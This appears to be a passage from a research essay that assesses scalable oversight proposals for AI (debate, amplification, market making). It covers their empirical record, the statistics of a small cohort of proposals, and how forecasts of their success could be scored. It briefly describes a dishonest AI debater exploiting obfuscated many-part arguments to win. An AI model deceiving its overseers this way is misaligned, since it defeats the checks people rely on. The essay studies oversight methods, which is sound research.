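The benefit of debate is still mostly potential, but it could be large. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, so a method that reliably beats consultancy might improve a very common use of AI. However, Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between overseer and system, but the rates for all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger, so debate may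 help less in the cases where people need it most.

A company that trusts an unsound oversight method can lose much more than it spent on the research, whereas an investor who buys shares in the stock market can lose no more than she paid. If a method has a 60% chance of being sound, as in the earlier example, and relying on a sound method gains 50 units while relying on an unsound one loses 100, the expected result is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, a loss of 10. This is a reason not to rely on a method after one good test, but it isn't a reason not to fund it, and the company could reduce the loss by keeping other safeguards. Skewed payoffs justify many cheap experiments only if someone carefully checks the methods that succeed before anyone depends on them.

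### What the disappointing proposals passed on

Defenders of early theory can also say that a failed proposal isn't wasted if someone learns from it. In the cohort, learning the prior led to the work on eliciting latent knowledge, market making led to a more general scheme, and obfuscated arguments led to prover-estimator debate.

These proposals mainly gave later researchers a clearer statement of a problem. That is useful, especially if it stops someone from spending years on a design with a known flaw. But none of the three examples has yet produced a method that works in training.

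Amplification gave more practical help, as one of the ideas behind the critics that led to OpenAI's code reviewer. But the reviewer should still be counted only once. If it counts as a success for recursive reward modelling, it can't also count as a separate success for amplification, although it can make the money spent on amplification look better used.

This defence also needs a limit, because almost any failure teaches something. A useful test is whether the failure led later researchers to do something differently. Prover-estimator debate passes, since its design answers a specific flaw. Ought's relay experiment is harder to credit, because many of the players could have learned from ordinary office work that catching up on notes is difficult.

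### What thirteen cases can support

Thirteen overlapping proposals are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Even if they were independent draws from a larger population, three successes in thirteen would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 54% for the true success rate. Two winning bets out of five would give an interval of about 5% to 85%. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about the labels.

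Hubinger's proposals weren't a random sample either, so even a precise success rate would apply only to ideas that looked promising to one well-informed person in 2020.

The small number of proposals is a bigger problem for people who cite debate as proof that early theory works than for people who doubt it. Showing that early theory works as a practice requires a success rate, and the cohort is too small to estimate one precisely. Claims about debate itself have to be tested in experiments, which can include as many questions and judges as researchers can fund. Counting the cohort still rules out the claim that early proposals generally worked as designed, because so far none has.

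### What would count as foresight

Someone shows foresight only if they made a prediction before the result and it came true for the reason they gave. Without the second condition, the economist who consulted a jeans maker would count as having foresight, despite being right for the wrong reason.

The 2018 debate paper made a small, specific suggestion, to give better judges more weight, that later helped in Carro and colleagues' experiments. The paper's larger claim has held up less well. Debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but mostly through the critic's first message rather than the longer exchanges the theory relies on.

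Leike and colleagues did better in expecting assistants to help by doing easier pieces of an evaluation, much as the later critiques of summaries helped people. They also predicted that this help would carry over from one generation of models to the next, which is still unresolved.

Predictions of failure deserve credit too. In May 2020, Hubinger warned that truth might not win debates if some positions were harder to defend for reasons unrelated to whether they were true. He suggested that arguments with many parts might be harder to defend. The problem of obfuscated arguments confirmed his general worry, but for nearly the opposite reason, because a dishonest debater benefits from making an argument with many parts. Ought's film-review study fits his reason better, since checking each step separately led people to reject sound arguments. Hubinger deserves some credit, but how much depends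 on which experiment is used to judge his prediction.

Nobody seems to have predicted in writing that debate would do better than the rival proposals. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), a study of people questioning a chatbot, mentioned debate and market making together and added that no such technique had been "proven out empirically". The clearest ranking from the time came from Hubinger's commenter, who put debate near the bottom.

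Probability forecasts would make the credit for a success much easier to judge. Suppose a cautious researcher had given each of the thirteen proposals a 20% chance of success, an enthusiast had given each 90%, and three succeeded. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. On the three successes, the enthusiast averages 0.01 and the cautious researcher 0.64, so anyone who looked only at debate, one of those successes, would have trusted the enthusiast. But on all thirteen proposals, the enthusiast averages 0.63 and the cautious researcher 0.18.

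Other fields already collect forecasts like these. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment. Their average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Evaluators should therefore compare a researcher's one good prediction with the average forecast of her colleagues.

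To earn credit for picking a success, a forecaster should also have to do better than a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found the result in its title across five studies in which behavioural scientists had forecast experiments. For alignment proposals, one such rule might be that those easiest for researchers to try will gain support first. That rule would probably have picked out narrow reward modelling and debate without any theory of why they should work.

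Nobody has trained market making's two models, M and Adv, so a researcher could still record her predictions before the results are known. She could write down how likely she thinks it is that training will make M better at predicting people's final opinions, and whether she expects the improvement to come from Adv's arguments or just from practice at predicting people. Training a second copy of M on the same questions without Adv would show whether she was right about the reason.
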